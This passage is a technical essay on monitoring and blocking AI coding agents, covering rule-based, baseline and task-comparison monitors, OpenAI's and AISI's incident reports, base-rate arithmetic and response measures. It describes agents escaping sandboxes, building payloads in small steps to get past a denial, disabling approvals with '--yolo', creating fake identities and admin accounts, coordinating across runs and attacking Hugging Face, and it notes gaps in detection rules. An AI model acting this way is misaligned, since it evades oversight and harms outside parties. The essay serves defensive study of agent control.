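The default rules cover much of the catalogue above, including credential files, destructive commands, Git hooks and attempts to disable the agent's sandbox. One sample rule blocks commands that send text straight into a shell. It searches for `| sh`, `| bash` or `| zsh`, so it misses `|bash` without the space. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, published a fuller version that includes the forms without a space. Both versions would also block `cat tool.tar.gz | sha256sum`, because `| sha256sum` begins with `| sh`. That command only calculates a file's checksum, which careful developers do before running a download. Neither version detects when an agent saves a script in one command and runs it in the next.

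Prempti evaluates tool calls, so it cannot observe what a program does at the kernel level. Grasso gives the example of an agent that compiles a malicious program and runs it as `./main`. Prempti also runs without administrator rights and keeps the user's own rules in the home directory, so an agent running under the same account may be able to interfere with it.

Hernández and Lo Prete wrote rules for the kernel level instead, covering Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Their rules raise an alert in four situations:

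- someone installs one of these agents on a machine;
- an agent's process reads a sensitive file;
- a process that isn't part of the agent opens the agent's settings directory, which holds access tokens;
- someone launches an agent with an option that turns off its safety controls.

The monitoring rules look for signs that don't depend on the kind of attack. A planted comment and a malicious tool server may both lead the agent to read a key, and one rule covers both. The rule about launch options has the further advantage of raising an alert before the agent has done anything. But a backup program that copies the home directory would also open the agent's settings directory, so each organisation needs its own list of exceptions.

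Both accounts come from the makers. Sysdig provides its rules to paying customers and says it tuned them on production systems, but neither account includes recall or a false-positive rate. Fixed rules are easy to inspect and quick to run, and they suit behaviours with a definite sign, such as an agent switching off its own approvals. They work less well when a command is appropriate for some tasks but not others.

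### Departure from a baseline

A monitor can instead learn what is normal and report anything else. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied this idea to system calls. They recorded the short sequences of calls that a program such as the mail server `sendmail` makes in normal use, then looked for unfamiliar sequences during attacks.

Suppose a small program normally makes these seven calls: open, read, write, close, open, read, close. A monitor that looks at three calls at a time stores five sequences:

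- open, read, write
- read, write, close
- write, close, open
- close, open, read
- open, read, close

The program later makes eight calls: open, read, write, close, open, read, unlink, close. The `unlink` call deletes a file. A trace of *n* calls contains *n* − *k* + 1 sequences of length *k*, so this one contains six sequences of length three. Four are in the store. The other two, "open, read, unlink" and "read, unlink, close", are new, which gives a mismatch rate of 2/6, or 33%. The monitor raises an alarm if the rate exceeds a threshold chosen from normal runs.

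The method works for a mail server because the server's code limits what it can do and it does the same job every day. An agent with a shell runs whatever programs its task needs. A monitor trained on an agent fixing Python tests has no sequences from a C compiler, so the first task that compiles C will set off alarms. The team can keep adding sequences until the alarms stop, but by then the store will include downloads, deletions and permission changes, because legitimate tasks will have needed them.

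System-call names alone are also not enough to judge harm. Deleting the build directory produces much the same calls as deleting the developer's only copy of the source code. The difference is in the file names, which the 1996 method did not use.

Hernández and Lo Prete compare coding agents to people at a keyboard, because the prompt determines what an agent does and changes every time. They still consider profiles of normal agent behaviour promising, but an unsolved problem. Profiles should work better for an agent with one narrow job. For example, an agent that only sorts support tickets has little reason to start a compiler, so an alert when it does would be worth reading.

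### Comparison with the declared task

The remaining approach is to compare the agent's actions with what someone asked it to do. Running a command with `sudo` fits a request to set up a build server but not a request to correct the spelling in a README. Tether makes a simple version of this comparison, using lists of permitted hosts and paths for each task. Where a list isn't enough, a second model can check whether the trajectory fits the request, as in AgentSight.

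OpenAI argues that a monitor for long tasks should assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. This is the best available way to detect repeated attempts at a refused action, because the attempts share a purpose but may have no text in common.

The comparison depends on knowing the task, and the agent may have received conflicting instructions. OpenAI asked its long-running model to work on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, and to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's own instructions told participants to submit results as a GitHub pull request, and the model followed those. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so it spent an hour finding a weakness and then uploaded the result. A monitor that treated the benchmark's instructions as the task might have approved the upload.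 Catching it required a monitor that gave priority to the user's instruction.

A model that reads whole trajectories will also read any instructions planted in them, and those instructions might influence its verdict. It can also misjudge whether the user consented to an action, as Claude Code's classifier sometimes did.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

The largest published use of this approach is at OpenAI. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that by March the company had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, across tens of millions of trajectories. A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending. It read the whole conversation, including the agent's hidden reasoning, tool calls and their results, and looked for conduct that didn't fit the user's intent or the company's rules.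 It categorised suspicious cases, rated their severity and passed them to human reviewers.

About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, at most roughly one per ten thousand trajectories. Many came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

In one case, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it, including building a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to a method that obeyed the restriction. Monitoring led OpenAI to the cause, which a gate might not have done. The company's own standing instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and changing them made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

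The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so this gives little information about misconduct that both they and the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed in real work. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups. The uncovered sessions aren't a random sample, and an unusual local setup may also lack other controls.

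A review after the session comes too late to interrupt the agent. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI suspended internal access to it and built a monitor that follows the agent's trajectory during the session. If the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards, which also included further training of the model, caught considerably more misaligned actions, but it gives no figures. The replays are also an imperfect test because the model doesn't always attempt the same actions again.

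OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, which is debatable for some of them. In one, the model unnecessarily launched a second Codex session with `--yolo`, which turns off the sandbox and approvals. Hernández and Lo Prete's rule about launch options is meant to catch this. In another, the model found that its shell commands were hanging and ran `kill -9 -1`, which would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command did no damage, but only because it timed out.

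By late October, OpenAI had expanded the system, as it described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises how its parts work together:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, select cases for review. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, to find out what they miss. Internal Codex sessions and the training runs of the most advanced models skip this stage and always get a review.
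2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For Codex sessions and training runs, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards a review at least every 30 minutes.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events from the available transcripts, and can write and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. Separate investigators handle security and alignment.
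4. People respond to the cases that may need intervention.

The random 5% is a good safeguard because it gives OpenAI an independent sample for estimating what the first-stage probes miss, but it can only reveal failures that the later stages recognise.

BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports how quickly monitoring raised alerts in two cases. In a September training run, a model used a DNS misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In a replay of the July attack on Hugging Face, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. These times are fast for a security team, but an agent that completes a loop every two seconds, like the one Sysdig recorded, could take about 540 actions in 18 minutes.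 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly places monitoring alongside sandboxes and safeguards that block actions.

### The AISI runs

A July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, shows what can happen without monitoring designed for agents. AISI was testing seven models on simulated corporate networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. According to AISI's August *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

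| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

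The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI discovered them on the morning of the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The agents' own behaviour varied too much to provide a baseline, but the alert worked because AISI's research systems rarely had a reason to use Tor. If the agent had created its accounts without Tor, it would not have triggered this alert, and traffic to GitHub alone would have looked normal on a system with open internet access.

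AISI concluded that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Other signs were available. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs and the GPT-5.6 Sol run used public tunnelling services, which make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic later examined eight other Mythos 5 runs and found that in six of them the model had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. Repeated failed logins are among the oldest signs in security monitoring, and a fixed rule could have reported them.

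Coordination between the agents would have been harder to detect. One agent published the password to its own GitHub account so that agents in other runs could use it, and later left instructions for working together. Other agents found and reused both. A monitor that checked each run separately would have recorded another agent logging in with valid credentials. It would have had to compare accounts and web pages across all the runs to detect the connection.

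Comparing the agent's actions with its declared task would have had problems too, because some instructions mistakenly prohibited the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with such instructions. A monitor would have been right to flag those attempts, but the instructions were partly at fault. AISI notes that agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

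The rates apply to hard tasks under unusually permissive conditions, so they don't predict how often a coding agent would do the same in a company. Anthropic and AISI both found in October that newer models did far less of this, but those results may not be reliable predictions either. Anthropic suggested that improved training might be part of the reason, while AISI couldn't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised a test. If they were, only records from real work can show how an agent behaves there. AISI is now building monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and has searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour.

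## The limits of monitoring as a gate

Monitoring that can block an action during a run, like the system AISI is building, also works as a gate. Its mistakes then stop harmless work or let harm through, as well as wasting a reviewer's time. How far a team can rely on it depends on how rare harm is, what a single run can reveal, how clear an action's purpose is and how soon the monitor returns a verdict.

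### When almost every command is harmless

Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and a gate has the error rates that CARE had in its test: a recall of 75.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.91%. An organisation's agents run a million commands:

- 100 commands are harmful. The gate stops 76 of them and lets 24 through.
- 999,900 commands are harmless. The gate stops about 9,100 of them.

Fewer than 1% of the commands the gate stops are harmful. In CARE's test the share was 98%, because 40% of the test commands were dangerous. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real-world results depend on the true ratio of safe to dangerous commands, which nobody can estimate from public collections alone.

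If *b* is the share of commands that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of stopped commands that are harmful is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With CARE's rates, the formula gives:

| Harmful commands | Stopped commands that are harmful | Harmless commands stopped for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (CARE's test) | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 1.2 |
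| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 1,200 |

The argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which uses the example of a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a monitor catches both and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones.

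Better recall would barely increase the share of stopped commands that are harmful. In the example with a million commands, catching all 100 harmful ones would raise that share from 0.8% to 1.1%. For half the stopped commands to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 13,000 harmless commands. A test the size of CARE's can't confirm a rate that low. Even if CARE had made no mistakes on the 329 safe commands, its true false-positive rate could have been as high as 0.9%. A team would need to test about 39,000 safe commands without a single error to be reasonably sure that the rate was no higher than one in 13,000.

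Axelsson was mainly worried about the person who receives the alarms. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested to him that most would lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He found no such experiments in computer security, but in Anthropic's later study of approval prompts, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which fits his expectation.

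The figure of one in 10,000 is only an assumption. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents raised moderate alerts on at most about one trajectory in 10,000. A trajectory usually contains many commands, so the rate per command could be much lower. It could be far higher for an agent that has just read a planted instruction.

### Making false alarms cheaper and rarer

A gate can let the agent try something else, as auto mode does, instead of sending every stopped command to a person. In CARE's trial on ordinary tasks, this raised the average number of turns per task only from 1.69 to 1.70. The base-rate problem is much more serious when each alarm wakes an engineer, suspends an agent or cancels a key.

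A team can also give the gate fewer harmless commands to check. Suppose a sandbox confines the damage from most mistakes, and all 100 harmful commands are among the 10,000 that try to leave it. If the gate checks only those 10,000, it still stops 76 harmful commands but only about 90 harmless ones, so 46% of its alarms are real. Codex's Auto-review uses this arrangement. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because requests to leave a sandbox look more like attacks than ordinary commands do, which may raise the false-positive rate.

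A monitor can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. As a rough estimate of the benefit, if a second check with the same error rates reviewed everything the first one stopped, and the two made their errors independently, about 58 harmful and 83 harmless commands would still be stopped. That would make 41% of the alarms real, but 42 harmful commands would get through instead of 24. Two language models trained on similar data probably share many errors, which would make the second check less useful. If the agent keeps working while the monitor waits, it may also finish the harmful action before the monitor responds.

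### Errors over a whole session

An agent may run hundreds of commands on one task, and the gate can misjudge any of them. If its errors are independent and its false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of at least one wrongful block in *n* harmless commands is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At CARE's false-positive rate of 0.91%, that chance is 20% for 25 commands, 60% for 100 and 99% for 500.

CARE's 0.91% is the rate of wrongful blocks per command, so it isn't comparable with Tether's 4.7%, which is per trajectory. At CARE's rate, about 5% of five-command trajectories would contain a wrongful block. The base-rate problem also applies to trajectories. Sistla and colleagues concede that most of what Tether blocks in real use will be harmless, because attacks are rare. If one trajectory in a thousand were harmful and Tether caught every one, about 98% of the trajectories it flagged would still be harmless.

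Real errors tend to come in clusters. The version of CARE without a language model blocked six safe commands in the main test, and three of them used `rsync` to copy files between machines. A team that deploys its software with `rsync` might run into that error every day, while another team might never see it. One new rule can remove a whole cluster of errors.

Repetition also affects recall, but how depends on the attack. Suppose a gate has an independent 75.9% chance of stopping each harmful command. If an attack needs three in a row, all three get through only 1.4% of the time. If any one of three different commands would be enough, at least one gets through 56% of the time. A fixed check gives the same command the same verdict every time, so a blocked agent has to find a different form of it. A language model may change its verdict on an identical command.

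Recall measured per trajectory can also hide late detection. If an agent deletes a database in its fourth command and the monitor raises an alarm at the sixth, a test may count the trajectory as caught. That is fair if the monitor is only meant to raise alarms, but a gate needs to block the fourth command before it runs.

### What a single run can reveal

Even a gate that never misjudged a command could not enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the program's past steps and its next one, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

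Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. If a run of a program breaks a safety property, it does so within a finite number of steps, and every other run that begins with those steps breaks it too. Nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation, so the monitor can stop the program at that point.

One of Schneider's examples is the rule "never send a message after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states:

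1. It starts in the state "nothing read", in which the program may send messages.
2. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the state "file read" and stays there.
3. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it before the message leaves.

Now suppose an agent creates a temporary administrator account, and a rule requires it to remove the account eventually. After 10,000 commands the account still exists, but the agent could remove it with the next one. There is never a point at which the run has definitely broken the rule, so a monitor of this kind can't enforce it.

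A deadline only partly helps. If the rule allows the agent at most 50 further commands while the account exists, the monitor can stop the agent before command 51. The agent has then obeyed the rule, even though the account still exists. If the deadline is one hour instead, the monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock. Basin (2012) later refined Schneider's setting to overcome several of its limitations. A monitor that can add actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. In practice, the easiest solution is to let the harness remove the account when the session ends.

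### Stricter rules and their cost

A monitor can also miss a leaked secret because it observes only one run. Suppose an agent reads a customer's medical file and then posts "Report ready" on a public page. If the agent would have posted "Report delayed" for a patient with a certain illness, "Report ready" reveals that this customer doesn't have it. Detecting the leak requires knowing what the agent would have posted if the file had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

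The usual solution is over-approximation, in which the monitor enforces a stricter rule whose breaches it can detect. An agent that may not send anything after reading a file can't put the file's contents in a message. But the rule also blocks harmless work, since an agent that has read the project's README could no longer download a package or push its changes. Schneider points out that, in the extreme case, a rule that permits no runs prevents every breach along with all useful work.

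Tether's labels are a compromise. They restrict only what the agent does with sensitive data, but searches with `grep` still cause false alarms. Sistla and colleagues accept that Tether can't precisely rule out indirect leaks like the one in the medical example, because that would require comparing many possible runs.

In Schneider's framework, a policy can be split among several monitors. If each monitor enforces one rule and all of them must allow an action, together they enforce the whole policy. But when the monitors are imperfect, each additional one adds its own false alarms.

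Schneider's limit doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs. A reviewer who reads a script's source code can find a branch that the current run won't take, such as one that deletes files only on Fridays. Schneider left open how much more such tools can enforce. These tools are less useful for checking the agent itself, because its next command doesn't exist until the model writes it. A language model acting as a gate could also predict, perhaps correctly, that an agent will never remove its temporary account, but it can't guarantee that the prediction is right.

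### Ordinary commands with the wrong purpose

Even a rule about a specific action may not distinguish acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. Thakker's allowlist for coding agents, for instance, includes read-only Git commands. A developer who wants to know when a bug first appeared would want the agent to search the project's history with `git log`. But if the task tests whether the agent can fix the bug without help, the same command may lead it to the finished solution. The agent is permitted to run the command in both cases, and the command's text and the flow of data are the same.

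OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes this problem in training. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the incident and found that most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history. The report also notes that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so the boundary is hard to draw.

Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can stop harm of this kind without also blocking useful work. Banning `git log` would prevent the cheating but make the agent worse at finding bugs. A team can sometimes avoid this trade-off by removing the opportunity to cheat, for example by giving the agent a copy of the project without its history. That works for a test, but an agent maintaining a real product needs the history.

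The remaining option is a reviewer, human or model, that receives the user's request and judges whether the action serves it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran Auto-review on records of the agents' work. In these preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is encouraging, because many of those actions made sense only in light of the agents' goals. But OpenAI doesn't give the exact recall or the false-positive rate. The records also can't show how the agents would have responded to a refusal, and these agents had worked for days to get around obstacles.

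An agent's written reasoning can show its purpose much more clearly than a log of its network connections. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called its own attack "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. A gate that depends on reasoning can therefore lose recall when a team upgrades its agent, even if nobody changes the gate, so the team should measure recall again after each upgrade.

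A reviewer also needs to know whose goals count as part of the task. In the same incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents that didn't consistently distrust goals passed on by others. A reviewer that treats every message in the conversation as part of the task may make the same mistake.

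### A check that blocks and an alarm that follows

A gate blocks an action until it passes a check. Delayed monitoring lets the action take effect and raises an alarm later. Suppose the alarm comes a time *d* after the action, the response takes a further time *r*, and the harm is complete a time *t* after the action. Delayed monitoring can prevent the harm only if *d* + *r* < *t*. Otherwise it can only limit what happens next.

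In OpenAI's September case, a person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes. That would be fast enough to stop a malicious script that an agent has scheduled to run in an hour, but too slow to prevent the deletion at PocketOS.

Blocking checks slow an agent down because it has to wait for each verdict. If a model takes 3.2 seconds per verdict, the median in Caper's test, 500 commands involve about 27 minutes of waiting. CARE avoids most of this delay because it consulted its model on only 23 of the 549 commands in its main test. Its median verdict took 0.24 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took about 50 milliseconds or longer.

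A team must also decide what happens when a blocking check returns no result. If the harness allows the action, an agent can get past the check by overloading it, but if the harness blocks the action, a fault in the check stops all work. In their benchmark, Sistla and colleagues treated a run as allowed if Tether's tracing timed out. This is strict scoring, because an attack counts as missed when tracing times out, but the same setting would be risky in a real gate.

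Few organisations may be able to block their agents' actions at all. Raconteur reports a Netskope survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals, in which 9% said their organisation could intervene before a harmful action was complete, and 24% could block some actions. Another 35% would find out from logs afterwards, and 32% had no record of their agents' actions. Raconteur's wording suggests that the last three figures are parts of the 9%, but the four add up to 100%, so they probably describe the whole sample. Netskope sells security products, and the article ends by sending readers to its website. The figures also rely on respondents' untested beliefs about their systems.

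### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident in July 2026 shows how much time can pass between an alarm and an effective response. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
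|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity inside the research environment. On-call staff advise that the evaluation doesn't have to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads responders to a compromised internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet. |
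| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to another investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face. |

Monitoring had therefore detected a problem two weeks before the attack began, and the longest delay was in the response. On 5 July, responders closed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents that had exploited them were soon active again. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't understand the significance of those messages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)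 reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack had ended and concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI linked that activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the attack.

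Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes an attack that agents coordinated over several days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents were involved and that OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 7 to 13 July. The independent account therefore supports OpenAI's description of the attack more than its account of the missed warnings in May and June.

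It's hard to say whether a blocking check would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so Auto-review wasn't in place. If it had been, it might have stopped most of the dangerous actions. But the agents shared their discoveries, so one action that got through could have helped many of them.

OpenAI took even longer to find out about the access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The access happened on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. Responding quickly doesn't shorten this kind of delay, because an organisation can only start responding once someone knows about the incident.

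### Suspending the agent

An automatic suspension removes the wait for a person. When the evidence passes a set threshold, a program outside the agent's sandbox can do the following:

1. It tells the harness to stop carrying out tool calls.
2. It pauses every process in the agent's container, including those running in the background.
3. It has the network proxy close open connections and refuse new ones.
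4. It saves the files, memory and logs for investigators, then alerts a person.

If an alarm might be false, pausing the agent's processes is better than ending them, because the agent can continue where it stopped. Even so, suspending an agent needs stronger evidence than refusing a single command. In the example with a million commands, the gate stopped almost 9,200. If each stop led to a five-minute suspension, the agents would lose about 765 hours, nearly all of them because of false alarms.

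Suspension also requires a complete list of what to suspend. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations soon after the alert on 19 July. It had reported the whole family of research models as shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The company is now building a tool that can halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

Pausing an agent does not stop work it has already handed to another system. During the incident, agents created public entry points to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, and pausing the agents would not have closed them. Responders therefore have to look for everything an agent has created as well as for the agent itself.

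### Revoking its credentials

Revocation makes a credential useless even if someone has copied it. How quickly it takes effect depends on how a service checks the credential. If the service looks up each token in a central list, it can refuse a revoked one immediately. But many services verify a token's signature and expiry date without checking whether it has been revoked, so they accept it until it expires. Short token lifetimes limit how long a revoked token remains usable.

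Responders also have to find any credentials the agent has created for itself. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The day before, agents running on a different model had found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to issue a new administrator credential. Anyone with such a key can replace a revoked token in moments, so the organisation also has to change the key. That usually invalidates every token signed with the old key, including those that legitimate programs use.

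An organisation can't revoke every credential its agents might use. The agents used Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet. OpenAI could report the tokens, but only Hugging Face or the owners could cancel them.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a system's files or data at one moment. Restoring it undoes deletions and other unwanted changes made since then, but also any legitimate work. With hourly snapshots, a team loses half an hour of work on average if it notices the problem at once.

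The team also has to choose a snapshot from before the harm began. If it takes one every day and keeps each for a week, a hidden program that an agent installed nine days before anyone noticed will be in every remaining snapshot. Nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery of the connection. Backups should therefore go back further than the longest likely delay in detection.

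If the team can't tell when the compromise began, it may have to rebuild the system from trusted software instead of restoring a snapshot. OpenAI did this for the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. A rebuild takes longer, but it doesn't depend on finding a clean snapshot.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Each of these measures repairs a different kind of damage:

| Effect of the agent's action | Suspension | Revocation | Snapshot |
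|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to do more harm | Prevents it | Prevents what needs the credential | No help |
| It has deleted files or a database | No help | No help | Restores them, if a clean copy survives |
| It has leaked an access key | No help | Makes the key useless | No help |
| It has leaked private data | No help | No help | No help |
| It has sent an email or a payment | No help | No help | No help |
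| It has changed another company's system | No help | May prevent further access | No help, unless that company has its own |

If an agent uploads an access key and a customer's medical record, the organisation can replace the key but can't make the record private again. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. Deleting the public dataset prevents new downloads but doesn't recover any copies already made. An organisation may be able to recover a mistaken payment or have an email deleted, but only if the bank or the recipient helps.

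Teams can decide where an agent should wait for a check based on whether its action can be undone. If an agent works in a folder with protected snapshots, it can delete files there and a monitor can review the deletions afterwards. An upload, an email or a payment needs a check before it is sent, even if the check takes several seconds or interrupts a person.
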